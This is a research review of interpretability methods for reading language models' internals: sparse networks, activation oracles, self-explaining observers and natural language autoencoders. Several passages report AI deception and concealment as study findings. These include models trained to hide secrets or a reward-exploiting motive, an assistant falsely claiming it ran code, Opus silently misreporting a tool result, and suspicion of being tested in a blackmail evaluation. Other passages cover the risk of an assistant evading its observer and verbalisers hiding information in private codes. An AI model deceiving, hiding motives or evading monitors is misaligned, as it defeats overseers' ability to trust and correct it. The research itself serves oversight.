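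In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned it on sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person also works. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Yet many of the pruned circuits used the shortcut and failed on those sentences. Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training, and used a harsher form of pruning that sets nodes to zero instead of their average. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition reports similar trouble and suggests removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, as in SPD and VPD.

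Sparse networks can also be studied without pruning them for a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, in text the language model hadn't been given. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. About 15% of the non-zero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues reliably passed. In a pair of models with the same design, 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training therefore makes single weights much easier to describe, but most still have no short description of this kind.

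Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model improves both, but the researchers haven't kept their models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. In a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside, accepted because it makes the circuits so clean.

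To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, joined by "bridges". Before each attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training includes runs that switch from one model to the other partway through, and the final output of these runs has to match the dense model's. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal from double to single quotation marks and sent the change across a bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

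These results are preliminary and, like the steering experiments on Gemma, show only that the dense model responds to the edited signal. A sparse model used by itself needs no separate explainer, since its weights are the computation. But when it is bridged to a dense model, it becomes an explainer of that model and can be unfaithful in the same way as a transcoder.

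## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

A person has to work out what features, graphs and weights mean. Language models can explain in words how they reached an answer, and many write out their reasoning before answering, but either account may leave out what mattered. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, but its attribution graph showed a different method.

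Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured a similar omission. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions followed by a hint such as "Hint: A", and chose the questions so that the hint changed its answer about half the time. When asked whether its answer would change without the hint, the model said yes only 8.6% of the time. Even if every yes was correct, it missed about five in six of the cases where the hint had mattered. The model was answering a direct question in this test, but Li and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found similar omissions in written reasoning.

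Another option is to train a second language model to read the target's activations and answer questions about them, without relying on the target's own account.

### Activations in place of words

An activation from a model's residual stream is a list of numbers with the same length as a token's embedding. A researcher can therefore write a question that includes a placeholder, give it to a second copy of the model, and insert the target model's activation at the placeholder's position. The second copy then processes the activation as if it were a word.

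Models not trained for the task can sometimes interpret activations this way, but only after a lot of adjustment. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a reader model to do it. The training data are artificial conversations in which an assistant follows an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The reader receives activations from a conversation, but not its text, and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction, and training adjusts the reader's weights to make that answer more likely.

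### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) set out to train language models that could answer any question about any activation. They made these oracles for four target models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. For the three open models, the oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra weights, and training changes only those weights.

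If h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the target's activation, the oracle continues from

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|,

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The rescaling lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes, but it also discards information, because a v of (0, 40) would give the same result. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the oracle's second layer, the numbers at the placeholder grew 100,000-fold during training.

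The training set has about one million examples, or 65 million tokens. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a passage and must write the text that came just before or after it. These examples need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, adapted from seven existing datasets. The remaining 64,000 come from LatentQA. The activations come from points a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target model's layers. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for Qwen3-8B and 90 processor-hours for Llama-3.3-70B.

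Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle, which was trained only on activations from the ordinary Gemma, named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama followed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used internals. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle. The best text-only method was to have the model continue a text that began with words like "The secret is".

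Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the oracles could reveal what a model had learned from extra training. They trained six models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They then ran each model and its original on a harmless request for a joke, gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations, and asked it what was happening in the text. An AI agent used the oracle's answers to guess what the training had been about. Its guesses scored about 2 out of 5, meaning they identified the subject but not that the advice was bad. An earlier method scored the same but needed separate tuning for each model.

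When a model gives information freely, asking it directly works far better than asking an oracle about its activations. After Karvonen and colleagues taught some models facts about 100 fictional people, the models answered open-ended questions about them with over 80% accuracy. Given only activations from a person's name, the oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the Haiku oracle was right 35% of the time.

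### Vague answers and reconstructed text

An oracle doesn't show how it arrived at an answer, so a reader can't easily tell a correct reading from a guess. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 paper by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, found that the Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to check. When asked for more detail, they confabulated, making confident claims that the activation didn't support.

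Some correct answers are also misleading because of what the paper calls text inversion. An oracle learns to predict the words around an activation, so it can reconstruct the text and answer from that. Given activations from a review that says "the food was cold", it might recover those words and infer that the writer was unhappy, even if the target had not represented that unhappiness. The Taboo test guards against the simplest form of this because the secret word never appears in the text. But if the activations come from a reply containing clues, the oracle could still reconstruct them and guess the word.

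*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the LatentQA questions, many of which probably can't be answered from an activation. Training on such questions may teach an oracle to guess. The paper replaces them with questions written by a language model, which splits the target model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part. Each question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text.

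This change raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Reading five neighbouring layers at once, training on text the target had written, and doubling the strength of the inserted activation brought the score to 0.435. The stronger insertion also raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in ability as marginal but find the new oracles much easier to use. They add that people could often learn as much by reading the target's written reasoning.

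The old oracles' poor results came partly from how researchers scored them. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only half the time because it almost always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and a score based on those probabilities was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

Ordinary behaviour is harder to explain than a planted secret. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a model did something unexpected and tested the causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and, in 26 of 30 attempts, misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently misled it.

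They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder (which learns to describe activations without labelled answers) didn't improve its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. A planted secret is easier to find because it appears as a concept unrelated to the rest of the conversation.

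The oracles explained some of the target's representation but little of its processing, to use Gilpin and colleagues' distinction. They might still help with questions that editing the prompt can't settle, though nobody can check the answers to those questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) put one such question to an oracle, asking whether a model thought it was being tested.

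### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on the model they had to examine read it worse than oracles trained on other models. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") and then trained an oracle on each version's activations. In the clearest case, where the models gave helpful hints and had no other extra training, an oracle trained on the ordinary Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time.

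When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle readily reported "moon" but not "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Each oracle could therefore still read the model, but had lost the ability to report one word.

Information about the secret word still reached the oracle. Although the oracle didn't name the word, small classifiers could identify it from the oracle's late activations far more often than chance. This evidence isn't conclusive because a classifier might recognise the particular fine-tuned model instead of the word, a problem that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for their classifiers on the targets' activations. More direct evidence comes from undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23, which made the oracle much more likely to name the word. Undoing it in the earliest layers didn't help.

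Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect with other models and less artificial behaviours. An oracle trained on a model fixated on Italian food rarely detected that fixation in other models, even when they had acquired it through a different kind of training. But it easily detected a fixation on submarines. The reverse was true of an oracle trained on a submarine-fixated model.

Their explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore anything that is always present in the target's activations. Suppose one number in those activations represents Italian food. In an ordinary model, it might be 0 for most texts and 3 for a text about pasta, so the oracle learns to mention Italian food when the number is 3. In the fixated model, it might be 3 even for texts about tax law or football. No training answer depends on this constant 3, and mentioning Italian food would usually be wrong, so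 the oracle learns to ignore it.

Some of these results may have another explanation. Fornasiere and colleagues built each oracle from the fixated or secret-keeping model, so in their version of the Taboo test, the oracle may have inherited the tendency not to say the word. Bersia and Gaintseva built their oracles from the ordinary Qwen and changed only the source of the activations, so inheritance is an unlikely cause of their results.

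Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how well an oracle does when its training starts from the model under study. In most published tests, the oracle starts from a clean version of that model, which exists because the researchers added the unwanted behaviour themselves. If a behaviour develops gradually during a model's original training, there may be no clean version. An oracle trained on an early checkpoint might avoid the problem, but they haven't tested this. They also studied a worst case, in which the behaviour was fully developed before the oracle's training began.

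### How sure an oracle is

Oracles don't normally indicate how likely they are to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to get a confidence score. It tests four oracles on models with secret words, using 6,000 samples for each method. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (chance is 0.5).

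| Source of the confidence score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| Its probability for the label "very high" | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.813 |
| Its probability for the answer it gave | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.905 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
| Its probabilities for a list of 20 words | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.959 |

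The confidence scores that the oracles write don't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. However, the probabilities inside the same oracles do separate right answers from wrong ones. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that the oracles have retained chat models' tendency to state high confidence whatever the question.

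Making the Gemma-2-9B oracle choose from a list of possible words also raised its accuracy, from 22% in free text to 59%. In free text, it often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password". An oracle's failure to name something is therefore weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it. Someone looking for an unknown hidden goal has to rely on free text, because they have no list of possible answers.

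Without a list, the best option is to ask repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. If researchers already know a few secret words, they can adjust the randomness of the answers so that the agreement rate roughly matches the chance of being right, and five words were enough for this. On the Taboo test, 46.6% of the answers were right before Bauer and colleagues filtered them by agreement. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the items remained. The filter removed nearly all of the wrong answers, but also about 60% of the correct ones. The filter also can't reveal a blind spot, since an oracle that has learned to ignore a concept is likely to leave it out every time.

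### Models that explain themselves

Li and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-8B overlooked the hints and also trained it to do better, using the results of interventions as the correct answers. In one task, the target completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" after the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the sentence, the location of the change and the new activation, and predicts whether the target's answer will change and to what. In another task, the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint.

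Li and colleagues also tested whether a model has privileged access to its own computation, meaning that it can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. The table shows how often each prediction was completely right.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
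| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training helped a great deal, and Qwen was the better explainer of Qwen. This advantage may not come from self-knowledge, because having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model. In a third task, where the explainer described features of Llama-3.1-8B, two close relatives of that model scored 77.0 and 77.1 out of 100, about the same as the model itself (76.2), while Qwen scored 70.3. A much larger Llama scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Similar activations can't explain the result on hints, where the explainer sees only text. But on that task, a copy of Qwen can find Qwen's answer to the original question by answering it, without knowing how the hint had its effect.

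Other work found no such advantage. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and also trained each on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a similar result, in which models guessed their own sampling temperature (the setting for how random their output is) no better than they guessed other models' temperatures. Training was still worthwhile, since on new cases the trained models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than Qwen3-8B.

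*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses self-explanation to catch misbehaviour. It adds a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer has the same weights as the user-facing assistant and can draw on the assistant's activations, but it answers questions about the assistant in the third person. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer reported that no code had run.

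The researchers trained the observer to predict what the assistant would do, and checked each prediction against several of the assistant's actual replies. They also gave the assistant hidden instructions and had the observer infer them from a reply. A second training goal kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original. The table gives average scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on new tests for problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on programming tasks.

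| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

The researchers attribute part of the observer's advantage to privileged access, because two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But those models are weak baselines, because an outside model without this training scored 0.828. The test of cheating had only 40 cases. All the tests had yes-or-no answers, so the results don't show whether the observer's longer explanations are accurate. When the observer reasoned in writing before answering, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as an outside model that also reasoned first.

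Unexpectedly, training the observer also made every other method work better on average on the retrained assistant. Simply asking the assistant now scored 0.892. The researchers don't know whether the assistant had become more candid, its internals had become easier to read, or it just behaved differently. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because it might learn to evade the observer.

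The observer learned only from the assistant's visible behaviour, so it may predict that behaviour well without describing the internal steps that produced it. The researchers suggest that future work could test this by changing the assistant's internal state directly and checking whether the observer's answers change to match.

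## Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle has to learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, and a leading question can prompt it to guess. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or answers. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation from the target model and describes it in ordinary language. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

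Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. They credit Chalnev, who had independently developed a closely related pair of models called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles.

### How the two models learn

Both models start as copies of the target. The verbaliser's prompt is a fixed instruction to describe an activation, and the activation replaces one word of the prompt, as in an oracle. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

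An unprepared verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut passages of text off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its summaries were guesses about the target. The verbaliser learned to produce Claude's summary from the target's activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

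After the warm start, nobody supplies any descriptions. For each activation h, the verbaliser writes several texts. If R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor rebuilds from a text z, then

error = ‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser can't learn this way because the error has no smooth path back through a choice of words. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, from a reward that in simplified form is

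reward = −error − β × drift.

Drift measures how far the verbaliser's next-word probabilities have moved from their values after the warm start, and β sets how heavily drift is penalised.

Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbaliser writes two texts. From the first, the reconstructor guesses (0.8, 0.6), a squared error of 0.08. From the second, it guesses (1, 0), a squared error of 0.8. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write texts like the first and less likely to write texts like the second. It also moves both of the reconstructor's guesses towards (0.6, 0.8), whether or not the texts are true. The reconstructor can therefore learn to extract information from a false statement, as long as the verbaliser makes that statement consistently.

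Only the warm start and the drift penalty keep the text readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalisers wrote garbled text even though the FVE rose. With both, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 and the text stayed in English, although the writing quality declined steadily. Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The trained verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so researchers can't run it on every token of a long conversation.

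### Evidence from Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the rhyme "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break before the second line also mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and gave both versions to the reconstructor. The difference between its outputs is a direction in activation space:

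Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text).

Adding this direction to Opus's activation at the line break succeeded in about half of the attempts, and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". Some other endings were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus. In Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

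Since the edited text contained "mouse", the edit might just have made that word more likely. In another experiment that avoids this problem, a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one token of the prompt and steered Opus with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit concerned only the reward, so the description seems to have captured something that Opus used to choose its answer. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

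The NLA also helped researchers find a fault in training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language Opus was about to use and almost never named any other. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong evidence that the NLA can lead researchers to a correct hypothesis, because the training data exist independently of the verbaliser's descriptions.

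In a third case, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

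### Suspicions and hidden motives

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning in one transcript never mentioned a test. However, an NLA description of the same transcript included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

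Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by describing 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript if any description referred to being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion. On seven of those ten, Opus's output never expressed suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% for a popular set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations.

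No one can observe what Opus believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered Opus towards an internal direction representing being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The absolute rates mean little, because the rule that any one of 50 tokens is enough to count is arbitrary, and on the blackmail test the NLA detected suspicion less often than Opus openly stated it. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. The steering result counts somewhat against this, since the direction came from comparing a prompt about testing with a similar prompt that didn't mention it. But adding the idea of a test to an activation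 might make the NLA mention tests whether or not Opus believes it is in one.

The researchers also tested whether an NLA could help AI agents discover a model's hidden motive. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It had dozens of resulting habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed its reasons for them. Without access to the model's training data, agents with an NLA found the motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

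Most attempts still failed, and the NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. An NLA for a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not the motive. The answer may also have come partly from the verbaliser's own weights and not only from the activation, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the secretive model, which was trained on invented documents about these biases.

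### How many claims are true

An NLA's claims about the target's text are easy to check, and many are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare Opus's NLA descriptions with the text. About 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

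Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking a single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although this difference should have made confabulation less common.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and found that they made more unsupported claims and wrote worse as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in these NLAs' descriptions were contradicted by the text or absent from it. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description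 gave three wrong names.

Yet these descriptions contained a lot of information. A language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. An unsupported claim isn't always a misreading, since a model may infer something that the text doesn't state, but that can't explain three wrong names for one person.

### Private codes

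The verbaliser might also pass information to the reconstructor in a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so little of the information depended on exact wording. Condensing them to two or three sentences lowered it much more, as expected, because this removes content.

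Paraphrasing can't detect every code. If the verbaliser always writes "mirror" when the text mentions a lamp, and the reconstructor has learned to read "mirror" as "lamp", a paraphrase will keep the false word and the reconstruction will still work. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in small models trained on stories with known facts. They appeared in all five runs of ordinary training. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the share of coded claims that affected its output fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

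Dingeto also examined the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by reversing one specific claim at a time in its descriptions. The reversal noticeably changed the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That is a lower bound, because a similar test often missed a topic known to be in the activation. Still, paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking its content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to depend much more on the gist of a description than on its particular claims.

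### A false start

The warm start might determine how truthful an NLA becomes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a July 2026 experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. For the warm start, the researchers had Claude write false statements about each passage. After reinforcement learning, this NLA had an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a control that started from ordinary summaries. But only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text ("plausible," in the experiment's terms), compared with 7.6% for the control.

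One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of most passages correctly, which helps a great deal in rebuilding an activation. When the researchers kept only the part of Claude's summaries about the end of the passage, the FVE still reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor learned to use.

Reinforcement learning did remove text that carried no information. In another run, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. But false statements can survive if they help the reconstructor. Even in the control, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. The model and its training set were small, and Opus's NLA made true claims far more often, although its FVE was no higher.

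### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't show that a description explains anything. For example, a description might read "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first clause identifies the state and the second describes what the state does, but the reconstructor may need only the first. Replacing the second clause with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. A false clause would score as well as a true one if it led to an equally accurate reconstruction.

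The deletion test supports the view that the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth. Removing false claims that were related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated ones. The claims in that test were also all about the text, not about what the model was doing with it.

The steering results are the best reply to this argument. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the rhyme, and changing "rewarded" to "penalised" altered the choice of number, so these words corresponded to something that Opus used. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence comes from Opus's behaviour, not the reconstruction score. They also leave open whether the second experiment changed a belief. A prompt saying even numbers would lose points might have had the same effect, so the altered state could be a representation of the instructions.

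Steering therefore supports the claims that researchers have tested this way, but not the many others in the same descriptions. Šekrst and Geld suggest making such tests routine. A researcher would edit a clause about what the model is doing and rebuild the activation from the edited description. If the activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score provides no support for the clause. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts. In the blackmail test, for example, researchers could remove the description's claim that Claude suspects a test, then see whether steering with the difference changes Claude's behaviour. A change would show that the internal state mattered to Claude's decision, but it wouldn't prove that Claude had believed it was in a test.

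Denamganaï proves a related point about reconstruction scores. Suppose a verbaliser V swaps the words "trademark" and "copyright" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor R swaps them back before reading. If s is the swap and s⁻¹ reverses it, then

(R ∘ s⁻¹) ∘ (s ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

The swap doesn't change the rebuilt activations, so it doesn't change any reconstruction score, but it would mislead a person reading the text. A reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean, though high scores and accurate words might still tend to occur together in practice.

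### True accounts and near misses

Denamganaï then tested whether descriptions help a reader reject a false account. A language model wrote a short, true account of each conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. Another language model had to pick the true account using either the conversation itself or the NLA's description of a single activation near its end.

Some accounts give themselves away by their wording, so Denamganaï also measured a floor, which is the score when the evidence comes from a different conversation. The gain is

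(score − floor) / (1 − floor).

A score of 0.615 against a floor of 0.563 is a gain of about 12%. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, including those for a linear probe that reads the activation directly. The first column of figures shows how well each method matched an account to the right conversation, with 0.5 being chance.

| Evidence | Finding the right conversation | Gain against near misses | Gain with the true account reworded |
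|---|---|---|---|
| NLA description | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Activation, read by a linear probe | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| The conversation | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |

The descriptions conveyed what a conversation was about but little of what separates a true account from a close falsehood. Gemma-3-12B's NLA did better, with a gain of about 25%. Some of the shortfall may come from the activation rather than the NLA, since a single activation near the end of a conversation needn't preserve every detail, and the probe did poorly too. Private codes don't explain the shortfall, because Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, could use Qwen's descriptions about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor could. There was some sign of a code when Qwen's reconstructor used Gemma's descriptions, but both NLAs had trouble with close falsehoods.

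Anyone who has the conversation can check such accounts without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the conversation can't settle. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe found relevant information in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and methods that read the descriptions gained at most 8%.

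### A richer reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the confabulation problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the verbaliser correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two average to (0, 0), as all four did. The best guess of length 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

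In the Flow-NLA method, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), the original could equally well have been (1, 0) or (0, 1). With the word "horizontal" in the description, the reconstructor can now identify the original as (1, 0), so the word reduces the error. The verbaliser's reward adds up these improvements over many levels of noise.

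The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Ordinary NLA, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions also had fewer writing defects, and readers could classify the text from them about as accurately as before. On two of the three models, they were slightly worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of their claims were still unsupported, because the new reward also favors whatever helps rebuild the activation. Lek and colleagues caution that this reward doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are faithful to the model's mechanism.

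### Changing the target model

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affect the reconstruction. The verbaliser raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences, but an independent check found no improvement. Training the target's activations to resemble their reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that probes could previously read.

The method that worked, RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read. During training, small linear classifiers try to detect those facts in the target's activations, and the target minimises

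language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss,

where w sets how much the second goal counts. In the artificial stories, new NLAs for these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The cost was a rise of only 0.001 in the language-modelling loss.

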